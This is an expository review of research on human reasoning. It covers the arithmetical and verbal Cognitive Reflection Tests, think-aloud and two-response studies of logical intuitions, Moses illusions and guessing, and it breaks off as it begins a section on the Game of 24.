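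Szaszi and colleagues found that both numeracy and reflectivity accounted for performance. *Cognitive Reflection Versus Calculation in Decision Making* (2015) reports two studies that calculated separate scores for reflection and numeric ability from people's CRT answers, and also tested their numeracy. Numeric ability was an important reason why people who do well on the CRT also make better decisions, though detecting and correcting intuitions mattered too. A low CRT score may therefore come from not checking, not knowing how to check, or both.

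High scores are ambiguous too, because numeracy can raise them in two ways. It can give people a method for replacing the lure once they doubt it. With enough practice, it may also make the right answer the first to come to mind, leaving nothing to correct. In *Mindware Instantiation as a Predictor of Logical Intuitions in Cognitive Reflection Test*, Burič and Konrádová describe a model in which fully automatic mindware can cue a correct intuitive answer.

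*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* includes a first-person account of solving the test's three problems. The writer is used to ratios and exponential growth, so the lures for the widgets and lily pads problems have no appeal and the correct answers come to mind immediately. The bat-and-ball problem still takes about a minute of effort because 10 cents remains so distracting. On the standard interpretation, the two effortless answers would count as evidence of reflection.

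## Verbal trick questions and how often people reconsider

If you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? The answer is second, because the leader is still ahead, but many people think "first". Like the bat-and-ball problem, the question has a tempting wrong answer, but rejecting it takes no arithmetic. It is one of ten questions in the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, which Sirota, Dewberry and colleagues developed in *Measuring cognitive reflection without maths* to separate reflection from skill with numbers.

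### Why researchers wanted a test without arithmetic

The arithmetical test measures numeracy as well as reflection. Sirota and colleagues also mention that women score lower than men on it, a gap that earlier studies had traced to numeracy and maths anxiety, not to reflection, and that many people have already seen the questions.

Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, had already written new questions to reduce the effects of familiarity and numeracy. In one of them, a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, and the solver must say how many are left. The answer is 8, and the lure is 7, which comes from subtracting 8 from 15. Sirota and colleagues objected that questions like this still look like sums, which could trouble people who are anxious about maths.

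They found or wrote 46 questions and tried out 26 of them online, on 203 people in a British sample and 252 in an American one. To be kept, a question had to have between 20% and 70% of people answering correctly, and no more than 40% who already knew it. The race question was the easiest of the final ten, with 70% of the British sample and 63% of the American sample getting it right. Here are three of the others:

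- Mary's father has five daughters, and four of them are Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. What is the fifth one's name? The lure is "Nunu", and the answer is Mary.
- A plane crashes, and half of it lands in the United States and half in Canada. Where do you bury the survivors? The lure is to name a place, but nobody buries survivors.
- The wind blows west and an electric train runs east. Which way does the smoke blow? The lure is "west", but an electric train makes no smoke.

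Seven of the ten questions, like the plane and train questions, contain a false assumption, and the right answer is to reject it. Almost everyone knows that survivors are alive, so a lack of mindware is less likely to cause errors here than on the arithmetical test. It could still cause errors on a question about how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, since some people may not know that the story is about Noah.

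At least one question also has a defensible "wrong" answer. The question is whether "the yolk of the egg are white" or "the yolk of the egg is white" is correct. The official answer is neither, because yolks are yellow. Someone who chooses "is white" may have taken this for a question about grammar, which is a fair reading, and in that case they have no error to discover by thinking further.

Sirota and colleagues compared the verbal test with a seven-question version of the arithmetical one. The correlations below are between scores on each test and other measures.

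| Measure | Verbal test | Arithmetical test |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| People's ratings of their own number skills | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Anxiety about maths | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Belief bias in syllogisms | −0.27 | −0.46 |

The verbal test depends less on numeracy but is still related to it, probably because general ability and careful reading help with both. Men and women did about equally well on the verbal test, but it is a weaker predictor of performance on some other reasoning tasks, including those that measure belief bias.

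Sirota and colleagues suggest this may be because errors on the verbal test are hard to detect but easy to correct. Someone who doubts "Nunu" only has to reread the words "Mary's father", whereas someone who doubts 10 cents still has to work out that the answer is 5. Sirota and colleagues didn't test this idea, but it implies that few people should reconsider a verbal question and still get it wrong, which researchers can check with think-aloud recordings.

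### Two studies of people thinking aloud

Byrd and colleagues recruited 99 people in public spaces on a university campus in the southeastern United States. They randomly assigned 47 to think aloud and 52 to work in silence. Everyone sat near a researcher and typed answers to the ten questions in the same order.

The researcher asked the think-aloud group to say everything they were thinking, without pause, from the moment they saw a question until they answered it. They were to speak as if they were alone in the room, without planning their words or explaining themselves. They practised by reading out a sentence and a number. If they went quiet for a few seconds, the researcher reminded them to talk. Anders Ericsson advised on the instructions.

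After each answer, people in both groups had to say whether they had thought at any point that the lure could be right. This lets researchers compare what people said while thinking with what they reported afterwards. But anyone who has just typed "Nunu" and is then asked about "Nunu" may suspect a trick in later questions. Byrd and colleagues checked whether people improved over the ten questions and found that they got slightly worse.

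That is only weak reassurance, because this study always asked the questions in the same order and the later ones are harder. In Sirota and colleagues' British sample, which saw the questions in random order, people averaged 65% on the questions that came first in this study and 46% on the last five. Participants in this study could therefore have learned to expect tricks and still done worse towards the end.

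For their second study, Byrd and colleagues paid 102 people to take the same test online while a web platform recorded their voices. All of them thought aloud. They knew their pay depended on providing usable recordings of their thoughts, which may have encouraged some to talk more.

### What counted as reflection

Byrd and colleagues define reflection as thinking that is deliberate and conscious. Thinking is deliberate if the person does more than accept their first response, and conscious if they can put some of their reasoning into words. Evans and Stanovich, by contrast, prefer to define Type 2 processing by its reliance on working memory, and they treat consciousness as a typical correlate.

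Raters applied the definition to the recordings by judging, for every answer, whether the person reconsidered their first response aloud and whether they voiced a reason for or against any response. In the first study, two students who didn't know the hypotheses rated the recordings, and then Byrd did. They rated each recording before learning the person's final answer, although what the person said must often have given it away.

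The raters agreed only moderately. Byrd and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.59 for whether people had reconsidered and 0.43 for whether they had voiced a reason. If two raters each answered "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of answers by chance. A kappa of 0.43 would then mean that they agreed on 71.5% of answers and disagreed on more than a quarter. For reconsidering, they would disagree on about a fifth. These figures are rough because the raters could also choose "indeterminate", but they show how much the ratings depend on judgement.

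In the second study, one author rated all the recordings alone. He knew the hypotheses, and there is no way to tell how often another rater would have disagreed.

The definition also requires thinking to be both deliberate and conscious, but the coders seem to have accepted either one. Byrd and colleagues describe the code they compared with test scores as "deliberate and/or conscious". A person who never doubts their first answer can therefore count as reflective by giving a reason for it.

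### How often people reflected

Each percentage below is a share of either the correct answers or the lured answers. Other wrong answers made up less than 2% of all answers in each study. The examples all concern the race question in the first study.

| Category | Example | In person (47 people) | Online (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and reflective | "1st obviously. No actually … 2nd." | 80.2% | 68.5% |
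| Correct but unreflective | "2nd" | 19.8% | 31.5% |
| Lured yet reflective | "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st." | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Lured and unreflective | "1st" | 71.5% | 75.8% |

The standard interpretation was right about 80.2% of answers in the first study and 68.5% in the second. The drop could be due to the different participants, the absence of a researcher or the change of raters.

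Reflection and accuracy went together. If 50 of 100 answers were correct and 50 were lured, the rates from the first study imply that about 54 would be reflective, and 40 of those (74%) would be correct. Of the 46 unreflective answers, only 10 (22%) would be correct.

Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Byrd as saying the recordings showed that doubting a first impulse and weighing reasons made people much more likely to avoid an error. That may be true, but the rates alone don't show that reflection caused the correct answers. As with the syllogisms, someone may reach an answer first and then find a reason for it.

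On the seven verbal questions with a false assumption, the right answer is nearly a reason in itself. Someone who says that electric trains don't make smoke has answered correctly and given a reason against "west", while someone who says "west" has given no reason. If the raters counted correct answers like this as reasons, some of the link between reflection and accuracy comes from the design of the questions. How often people reconsidered their first response would be a cleaner measure, but the published rates combine reconsidering with giving a reason.

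The lured answers that count as reflective also differ in kind. The person who wants to say "1st" hesitates, then says it anyway. Someone in the online study wondered whether the question was a trick but still settled on first place. Both seem to have doubted the answer without knowing how to resolve the doubt, rather than having argued for the lure. Byrd and colleagues suggest that future raters could separate reasons for a first response from reasons against it, which would help to distinguish rationalisation from a failed attempt at correction.

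### Silent controls and familiar questions

In the first study, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how many correct or lured answers people gave. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, but adds little to it because the study compared only 47 people who thought aloud with 52 who didn't.

With groups of that size, the study could easily have missed a change of one question in the average score. Among 270 people whom Sirota and colleagues tested at the University of Essex, scores on the verbal test had a standard deviation of 2.81 questions. If the spread was similar here, talking would have had to change the average score by roughly 1.6 questions out of ten for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The online study had no silent group, so it can't show whether talking to a computer at home affects people differently.

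Having seen the questions before made a much larger difference. About 27% of the people recorded in person, or roughly 13, mentioned knowing at least one question, including one who had seen them on TikTok. Online, 17% did. In both groups, these people gave more correct answers than the others, by 1.13 standard deviations in person and 0.90 online. With the spread of scores at Essex, that would be about three more correct answers out of ten.

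These people volunteered the information, so the comparison group probably includes others who recognised a question but didn't mention it. When Sirota and colleagues asked directly, 40% of their British sample and 16% of their American sample said they knew the race question.

Remembering the answers may explain only part of the higher scores. People who say they have seen the arithmetical test tend to score higher, but Sirota and colleagues cite a study by Meyer, Zhou and Frederick in which people who had actually taken it before did no better as a result. Perhaps people who enjoy trick questions and are good at them are also more likely to remember having seen them.

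Familiarity also makes the recordings harder to interpret. A person who remembers the race question may say "second" at once, which counts as correct but unreflective. Another may say, "Oh, this is the one where everybody says first, but it's second." That sounds like rejecting a lure, although they may never have been tempted to say "first". Byrd and colleagues don't give separate rates for people who were new to the questions, so it is unclear how much familiarity contributed to either category.

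### The same speaker under two coding schemes

Byrd and colleagues report that 19–31% of answers on the verbal test were exceptions to the standard interpretation, compared with 39–77% in a study by Szaszi and colleagues, who recorded people solving the arithmetical test. Because the two studies counted different things for correct answers, this gap is weaker evidence than it seems that the verbal test is much better at identifying who reflected.

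Suppose someone answers the race question by saying, "Second. Because I'd be taking that person's place, and the leader's still in front. Yeah, second."

| Study | What the raters judged | How they would classify this person | Fits the standard interpretation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szaszi and colleagues | Whether the person started with the right answer or approach | Correct start | No |
| Byrd and colleagues | Whether the person reconsidered or gave a reason | Correct and reflective | Yes |

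The speaker began with the right answer and then explained it. In Szaszi and colleagues' study, this answer would have been among the 77% of correct answers that Byrd and colleagues treat as exceptions, but in Byrd and colleagues' own study it would have been among the 80.2% that fit. The two schemes are sure to agree only in simpler cases, such as when a person says only "second", or says "first" and then changes to "second".

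The same thing happens with the arithmetical questions. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* gives, as its example of a correct start, a person who calls the ball x. A rater looking for a voiced reason might well count that person as reflective. Some, perhaps much, of the gap between 77% and 19.8% could therefore come from the coding rather than the tests. To find out, somebody would have to code both sets of recordings with the same scheme.

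The comparison is fairer for wrong answers, because both teams looked for signs that people had kept thinking about their first response. Szaszi and colleagues found such signs in 39% of people who answered incorrectly, while Byrd and colleagues found reflection in 28.5% and 24.2% of lured answers. Voicing a reason was enough to count as reflection in the verbal studies, so one might have expected their figures to be higher.

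These lower figures fit Sirota and colleagues' suggestion that errors on the verbal test are easy to correct once noticed. If people who doubt "Nunu" usually find "Mary", few of them will be among those who answer wrongly. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two studies also had different participants and raters.

### Whether correct answers followed the lure

The default-interventionist account predicts that people who answer "second" should usually have thought of the lure, "first", beforehand. Byrd and colleagues describe their findings in two incompatible ways. They begin their general discussion by stating that correct answers occurred after people had thought of the lure, but later write that people who answered correctly "were very unlikely to have considered the lured response".

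The answers people gave after each question can show which description is more accurate. People reported having considered the lure on an average of 6.13 of the ten questions in the first study (counting the silent group) and 5.37 in the second.

Take the first study. If people considered the lure on 6.13 questions, there were 3.87 on which they reported no such thought. Anyone who typed the lure as their answer had presumably thought that it could be right. Nearly all of the 3.87 must then be questions that people answered correctly, apart from about 0.17 on which they gave some other wrong answer:

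10 − 6.13 − 0.17 = 3.70

The average person therefore gave at least 3.7 correct answers without reporting any thought of the lure. If most correct answers had come after a thought of the lure, the average score would have been more than twice that, or over 7.4 out of ten. The same calculation for the online study gives 4.46 such answers, so the average there would have been over 8.9. Both scores are well above the averages in Sirota and colleagues' studies, which were about 4.2 for the people tested at Essex, 5.6 for the British online sample and 4.5 for the American one.

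Byrd and colleagues also found that people who considered more lures accepted more of them, and that the relationship was almost perfect. They take this as support for the idea that lures have a strong feeling of rightness. The result also fits poorly with the idea that people routinely think of the lure and then reject it, because considering a lure would then be a much weaker predictor of the final answer. The data support the later description that people who answered correctly had rarely considered the lure.

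This changes the meaning of the finding that 80.2% of correct answers were reflective. Suppose again that people answered half of the questions correctly, giving 50 correct answers in every 100. About 40 of the 50 would be reflective and 10 unreflective. At least 37 of the 50 would have come without any reported thought of the lure, and since only 10 of those could be unreflective, at least 27 must have been reflective. More than half of all the correct answers would then resemble "Second, because I'd be taking that person's place" rather than "1st obviously. No actually … 2nd", the example used to illustrate the category.

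The calculation is approximate because the reflection ratings cover only the 47 people who talked. The lure also probably occurred to more of the successful solvers than reported it. People gave their reports after answering, and they may have forgotten a thought of "first" that lasted a fraction of a second. Some may have thought the question was about answers they had seriously considered, and said "no" if they had dismissed the lure immediately.

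Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, interpret the two studies as broadly consistent with a default-interventionist view, with some exceptions. The ratings of reflection seem to support that interpretation, but the reports about lures do not. Byrd and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the view may be incomplete but not false.

The reports also make the verbal test look more like the arithmetical one. If people answered half the questions correctly, at most about 26% of correct answers in the first study and 11% in the second came from people who reported considering the lure. Szaszi and colleagues found that 23% of correct answers on the arithmetical test had begun with a wrong answer or line of thought.

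## Answering twice, first quickly and then with time to think

A person who says only "five" in response to the bat-and-ball problem may have silently rejected 10 cents, and an experimenter can't tell from the recording or the response time whether they did. In the two-response design, people must answer at once, then see the same problem again and can think for as long as they like. If the first answer is wrong and the final one is right, the experimenter can count a correction without relying on what people say about their thinking.

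### How the design works

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) used the design with syllogisms whose logic conflicts with belief and with base-rate problems, in which a stereotype conflicts with the make-up of a group. For example, participants are told that a person drawn at random from a group of 995 accountants and 5 clowns is funny, and they decide whether that person is more likely to be a clown or an accountant.

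The lure is "clown", but the correct answer is "accountant" unless being funny is extraordinarily good evidence. Suppose that 80% of clowns and 10% of accountants are funny:

funny clowns: 5 × 0.80 = 4

funny accountants: 995 × 0.10 = 99.5

A funny person in this study is then about 25 times as likely to be an accountant. The researchers avoided descriptions that would settle the question whatever the numbers were, such as "pregnant" for a group of men and women.

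With every restriction in place, a trial goes roughly as follows:

1. The participant sees four dots in a three-by-three grid for two seconds and has to remember the pattern.
2. The problem appears a line at a time. Once the question is on the screen, the participant has three seconds to click on an answer.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that answer from 0 to 100.
4. The participant picks out the dot pattern from four alternatives.
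5. The same problem returns with no time limit, and the participant answers again and gives another confidence rating.

The deadline leaves little time to deliberate, and remembering the dots occupies working memory, which Type 2 processing needs by definition. Bago and De Neys set the deadline at three seconds because 52 other people, asked just to read the problems and click on any answer, took an average of 2.9 seconds for the base-rate problems and 2.6 seconds for the syllogisms. Earlier researchers had used longer problems and needed a deadline of 12 seconds, which is plenty of time to think. Researchers also discard trials in which someone misses the deadline or forgets the dot pattern, because that person may have been deliberating.

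### The feeling of rightness

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook used the design in 2011 to study what makes people keep thinking. According to Ackerman and Thompson (2017), this work is based on the idea that Type 1 processing produces both an answer and a feeling of rightness, and that the strength of that feeling helps determine whether the person goes on to deliberate. Participants therefore rated how right their first answer felt before reconsidering it.

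Bago and De Neys report that Thompson and her colleagues found that people spent little time rethinking their first answers and hardly ever changed them. When people did change an answer, they had usually been less confident in it to begin with, and they took longer to give the final one.

The feeling that an answer is right seems to depend partly on how quickly the answer comes. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* reports that, in experiments with base-rate problems and inferences from "if" statements, faster answers felt more right, and that this feeling predicted how long people rethought and whether they changed their minds. This is a problem for anyone facing a lure, because a lure comes to mind quickly. In a separate review, Ackerman and Thompson accept that confidence guides effort even though it doesn't always match accuracy.

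In Bago and De Neys's data, people who stuck with their first answer had been about 15 points more confident in it than people who later changed theirs, but confidence was high whether the answer they kept was right or wrong. This feeling of rightness predicted whether people would change their answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was wrong. A weak feeling of rightness may not cause the rethinking, though, since a confusing problem could both lower confidence and take longer to think about.

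### Answers that were right from the start

Bago and De Neys ran four experiments online with different people in each. In the first, 101 people simply had instructions to give the first answer that came to mind. The second added the three-second deadline (104 people), the third used the dots without a deadline (99 people), and the fourth combined them (115 people), with the dots to remember until after the final answer. Everyone solved eight problems of each kind, half of them with a lure. Averaged over the four experiments, the answers to the problems with a lure fell into these patterns:

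| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

On the default-interventionist account, nearly everyone should start with the lure, so the answers should be mostly "wrong, then wrong" with some "wrong, then right". Wrong answers that people never corrected were indeed the largest group. But most of the people who finished with the right answer had also started with it:

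base-rate problems: 30.0 / (30.0 + 10.1) = 74.8%

syllogisms: 42.3 / (42.3 + 6.0) = 87.6%

Making deliberation harder did not reduce these early right answers, as it should have if they came from deliberation. On the syllogisms, the share of answers that were right both times rose from 35% with instructions alone to 50% with the deadline and the dots. Bago and De Neys concluded that people can have logical intuitions, meaning quick answers that agree with logic or probability.

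Base-rate problems and syllogisms offer only two answers, and many people consider the bat-and-ball problem a better example of an error that needs correcting. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, therefore repeated the procedure with that problem in seven studies, again using time pressure and a memory load. Many of the people who solved it after deliberating had already answered correctly under these constraints. The researchers suggest that these people deliberated to verify an insight they already had.

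This evidence complements Szaszi and colleagues' protocols, in which most correct answers also began correctly. A correct start in a protocol may be somebody setting up an equation, but the few seconds allowed for a quick first answer are hardly enough for that. However, the two-answer design is biased towards finding corrections. Someone who would normally go straight to "call the ball x" without ever thinking of 10 cents has to click on something before the deadline, perhaps picks 10 cents, and then works out the right answer when given time. The experimenter records a correction, although without the deadline there would have been no error to correct.

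### Why a few corrections can matter

It is tempting to conclude that deliberation does little if most correct answers are correct at once. That doesn't follow. Let a be the proportion of first answers that are right, c the proportion of wrong first answers that people correct, and h the proportion of right first answers that they spoil by changing them. Final accuracy is then:

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

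The expression adds the right answers that survive to the wrong ones that people put right. Take an invented case in which a = 0.20, c = 0.125 and h = 0:

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30

If 20 out of 100 people answer correctly at once, and 10 of the other 80 correct themselves after deliberating, 30 finish with the right answer. Deliberation then raises accuracy by half, from 20% to 30%, even though two-thirds of those 30 people were right from the start. Seven-eighths of the people who were wrong at first do not correct their answer.

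Deliberation raises accuracy only if people correct more answers than they spoil. When most first answers are right, spoiling even a small share of them can cancel the benefit. If 80% of people start with the right answer and 5% of them change to a wrong one, they lose 4 percentage points of accuracy. To make up for that, one in five of the people who started with a wrong answer would have to correct it.

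In Bago and De Neys's experiments, thinking again raised accuracy from 33% to 40% on the base-rate problems, but only from 46% to 48% on the syllogisms.

### Knowledge that has become automatic

To test whether correct intuitions come from mindware that has become automatic, Burič and Konrádová recruited 908 people through social networks and the websites of Slovak universities. They answered five CRT-style questions twice each, the first time under a memory load and a seven-second deadline. In one question, an apple and an orange weigh 160 grams together, and the apple weighs 100 grams more than the orange. The intuitive but wrong answer for the orange's weight is 60 grams, and the correct answer is 30.

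To measure mindware, the researchers later gave everyone 16 bare calculations such as 100 + 2x = 160, which need the same steps but have no lure. They counted how many each person solved and timed the correct solutions, assuming that people who have made the method automatic will be both accurate and fast.

People's first answers to the questions with a lure were right 38% of the time. Just over half of the right final answers (319 out of 604) came after a right first answer. Corrections were much more common than in Bago and De Neys's experiments. People corrected 41% of their wrong first answers, though they also abandoned a quarter of their right ones.

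People who solved more of the calculations, and solved them faster, gave more correct first answers. Together, the two measures explained about 10% of the differences in first-answer accuracy and about 16% of the differences in final accuracy. So knowledge helps at least as much when people have time to think as when they don't, and its link with first answers is too weak to show that automatic knowledge is the main source of logical intuitions. The first-answer scores were less reliable, however, which weakens any correlation with them and makes the comparison a little biased against the theory. Burič and Konrádová also couldn't combine accuracy and speed into a single measure of how automatic someone's knowledge was.

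There are two more reasons to be cautious about these data. If 908 people each answered five questions, there would be 4,540 answers, but the analysis of changes covers only 1,125 because the researchers dropped every trial in which someone missed the deadline or misremembered the dots. The people and questions that remain may be unusual. The participants also answered matching questions without a lure, and their accuracy on these rose from 76% to 95% when they had more time, a gain of 19 points compared with 16 on the questions with a lure. Many of the apparent corrections may therefore have come from people who hadn't finished reading or calculating the first time, rather than from people who overcame an intuition.

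### Moses, Snow White and the Stroop task

In the Moses illusion, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the story is about Noah. For *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) took 20 such questions from an earlier experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach and changed the wording slightly. One is about who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. Each question had four possible answers: the lure ("the prince"), an ordinary wrong answer ("the stepmother"), "This question can't be answered in this form", and "Don't know". Each participant saw half of the questions in a sensible form, for example with Cinderella in place of Snow White.

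In the first experiment, 100 people had five seconds for their first answer and had to remember a pattern of four crosses. The second experiment, with another 100 people, cut the time to four seconds and used five dots in a larger grid. The table compares the results with those from the other tasks, using only problems with a lure. The last column shows the share of correct final answers that had been correct from the start.

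| Task | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right in the end | Already right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate problems | 33% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| Syllogisms | 46% | 11% | 8% | 48% | 88% |
| CRT questions | 38% | 41% | 25% | 54% | 53% |
| Moses questions, 5 seconds | 20% | 21% | 6% | 36% | 53% |
| Moses questions, 4 seconds | 13% | 26% | 11% | 34% | 35% |

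Beucler and colleagues calculated the last figure for each person and averaged them, which gives slightly lower shares of 46% and 28%. By either method, in the stricter experiment, corrections outnumbered correct first answers and deliberation more than doubled accuracy. Extra time raised accuracy on the sensible versions of the questions by only 3 to 5 points, so most of the gain on the distorted ones can't have come from people having time to finish reading.

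The Moses results are probably the best evidence for correction that this design has produced. Most participants accept Moses at first, and most of those who eventually notice the mistake need a second look, though some notice it at once.

In *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023) extended the design from reasoning to tasks that need almost no knowledge. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and must name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that the word tends to interfere. The usual explanation is that people have to suppress the word before they can name the colour.

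In a Stroop task, which asks people to name the ink color of a word, fifty people gave their first answers while remembering six digits, with three-quarters of a second to respond. When the word and the ink disagreed, they took 0.58 seconds on average, compared with 0.89 seconds for a separate group who answered once without these restrictions. The researchers ran a similar study with the Flanker task, which asks people to report the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it point the other way. In both tasks, people who gave the right final answer had often given it the first time.

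This shows that a right answer can come quickly despite a strong competing response. It is less informative about reasoning, because people doing the Stroop task know before each word appears that they should ignore its meaning, and can prepare to do so. Readers of the bat-and-ball problem get no warning to ignore the number that comes to mind.

### Lucky guesses

With only a few seconds and a pattern to remember, people might click at random, and some random clicks will be right. Bago and De Neys, and also Beucler and colleagues, point out that people did much better on problems without a lure, which pure guessing can't explain. Burič and Konrádová argue that guesses would have been spread evenly over the three options in their study, whereas people chose the lure far more often than the other wrong answer. These arguments rule out everybody guessing all the time, but some people could have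 guessed some of the time.

Errors on problems without a lure can be used to estimate how many correct first answers were lucky guesses. When there are two possible answers, guesses are right as often as they are wrong. On problems without a lure, 8% of first answers to the base-rate problems and 23% of those to the syllogisms were wrong, even though both intuition and logic favoured the right answer. If all of these were guesses, and people guessed equally often on problems with a lure, lucky guesses would make up about 8 of the 33 percentage points of first-answer accuracy on base-rate problems and 23 of the 46 on syllogisms, or about a quarter of the correct first answers on one task and half on the other. The true shares may be smaller, since people can get an easy syllogism wrong by reasoning badly, but they could be larger if a conflict makes people more likely to guess.

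The CRT and Moses questions allow a similar check, because they had wrong options that nobody was likely to find tempting. In Burič and Konrádová's study, people chose the untempting option 11% of the time on their first attempt. If guesses were spread evenly, another 11 of the 38 percentage points of accuracy would be due to luck. On the Moses questions, people first picked the untempting option about 4% of the time in the first experiment and 8% in the second, while they first picked the right answer 20% and 13% of the time.

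On this estimate, more than half of the right first answers in the stricter Moses experiment would be lucky guesses. That is hard to reconcile with participants' confidence in those answers, which averaged 88%, about the same as for right answers to sensible questions. People who had clicked at random would presumably have known it and reported lower confidence.

Bago and De Neys also cite the consistency of participants' answers as evidence against guessing. About 60% of participants showed the same pattern of first and final answers on every base-rate problem with a lure, and about 35% did so on the syllogisms, whereas guessers would have varied more. Many of the consistent people may have given the lure every time, though, so their consistency is weaker evidence that the correct answers weren't guesses. Guessing probably inflates the number of logical intuitions, especially on syllogisms,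 but it can't account for all of them.

### Brief deliberation and practised solvers

A fast answer could also come from fast deliberation. This could have happened with Bago and De Neys's syllogisms, because the two premises were on the screen for up to four seconds before the conclusion appeared and timing began. Someone could work out what followed from the premises and then just check the conclusion. The base-rate problems are a better test because the crucial numbers appeared together with the question.

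A memory load doesn't fully rule out deliberation during the first answer either. Researchers keep only the trials on which people remembered the dot pattern, but people remember a four-dot pattern nearly nine times out of ten, so they may have had some working memory left for deliberating.

Tightening the restrictions did not reduce the number of right first answers in Bago and De Neys's experiments, but it apparently did in the Moses experiments. When people had a second less and a harder pattern to remember, right first answers fell from 20% to 13%, while final accuracy hardly changed. Some of the people who noticed the false name within five seconds may have been deliberating, or they may have needed the extra second to read properly. Beucler and colleagues cautiously define an intuitive answer as one that people give under these restrictions.

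People might also answer correctly at once because they have seen the problem before. Burič and Konrádová didn't ask participants whether they had, but they changed the wording and numbers of the original questions, so remembering the method would have helped but remembering "5 cents" would not.

The design can create practised solvers too, because people get unlimited time after each quick answer. Somebody who works out on the first base-rate problem that the large number should determine the answer can apply this at once to the next seven. Their later answers are quick but come from earlier deliberation. The third experiment in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* put the quick and unhurried questions into separate blocks, which avoids the problem for people who do the quick block first.

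Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, studied learning through practice by giving people 100 bat-and-ball problems and taking two answers to each. Among those who learned to avoid the lure, the improvement was as likely to begin with an immediate insight as with careful thought. So practice produces quick right answers, but not always through deliberation.

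In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving right first answers and at only 0.22 with correcting wrong ones. They concluded that capable reasoners mostly have better intuitions, and aren't especially good at correcting themselves. Part of the difference may arise because people with more capacity can read a problem and hold a dot pattern in mind more easily, so a deadline and a memory load should hamper them less.

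The claim that people who answer correctly have normally first rejected the lure still fails, because a practised solver who says "30 grams" at once has nothing to reject, wherever the skill came from. But the role of practice does undermine any suggestion that logical intuitions are inborn or that everybody has them.

### Doubts about wrong first answers

Researchers can use the confidence ratings to test whether people detect a conflict before they have had time to deliberate. If someone gives the lure without noticing anything wrong, they should be as confident as they are about a similar problem with no lure.

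Bago and De Neys found a small loss of confidence among people who gave the lure both times. It was about 6 points on the base-rate problems and wasn't statistically reliable on the syllogisms. People who gave the right answer both times also lost 5 to 7 points, which suggests that they were somewhat drawn to the lure. The loss was much larger, often 20 points or more, among people who changed their answer in either direction. Bago and De Neys take this to mean that most people have both a logical intuition and one that favours the lure, and that people are most likely to change their minds when the two are close in strength.

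The Moses questions gave similar results. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 72% for wrong first answers and 90% for right answers to sensible questions. In the second, the averages were 71% and 87%. Again, much of the gap came from people who later corrected themselves. People who never noticed the false name were only slightly less confident than normal, and in the first experiment this difference was no longer reliable after the researchers left out the "Don't know" answers.

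The gap looks larger in Burič and Konrádová's study, where confidence averaged 34% for wrong first answers to questions with a lure and 57% for right first answers to questions without one. But people who guess tend to be unsure and are more likely to be wrong, so guesses would lower the average for wrong answers even if nobody had noticed a conflict.

The ratings are good evidence that people who later correct an error often feel uneasy about it from the beginning. The evidence that everyone else also feels a conflict is weaker, and a loss of 6 points out of 100 may be too small for anyone to act on. People can also feel uneasy without having the right answer in mind. For example, someone may sense something odd about a question on Moses and the ark without having thought of Noah.

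### Finding reasons for an answer that is already right

Even if people often have the right answer within seconds, thinking further may help them explain why it is right. Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*. Across three studies, 300 participants solved bat-and-ball problems, solved base-rate problems or chose between risky options. They answered some problems under time pressure and others without it, and had unlimited time to justify each answer. The researchers counted a justification as sound if it referred to the right logical principle.

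In two of the three tasks, people who answered correctly were more likely to give a sound justification if they had been able to deliberate first. In the problem about the clown and the accountants, a sound justification would mention that there were far more accountants. Someone who had answered "accountant" quickly might say only that it seemed likely. Beauvais and colleagues suggest that deliberation makes intuitions "cognitively transparent", so people can see what their answer rests on.

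Guessing also complicates this result. Suppose that 40 people answer correctly under pressure and that 10 of them were lucky. Those 10 have no reasoning to report, so at most 75% of the 40 can give a sound justification. Correct answers given without pressure should include fewer lucky guesses, so a larger share would come with sound justifications even if deliberating had not helped anybody find a reason. The finding is more interesting, though, because people had time for their justifications. They could have worked out the principle after a quick answer, but in two of the tasks they did so less often.

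A person who can explain why the ball costs 5 cents can convince a friend who says 10, is less likely to be talked out of the right answer, and can apply the method when the numbers change. But people in the selection-task experiments also gave fluent reasons for wrong answers, so searching for reasons is most useful when it includes a real check, such as adding up the two prices and then comparing them.

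## The Game of 24 and deliberation as search

In the Game of 24, the player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each number exactly once. The bat-and-ball problem suggests an answer, but most people given 4, 9, 10 and 13 have no answer to accept or reject until they start calculating. Unlike Frederick's square root, the game also has no standard procedure to follow.

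Players can also tell whether they have succeeded. A player who reaches 26 knows to keep looking, whereas someone who answers 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem may feel sure and stop. Players have no intuitive wrong answer to overturn, so they use deliberation to find a solution, and they mostly fail by running out of time.

### A search drawn as a graph

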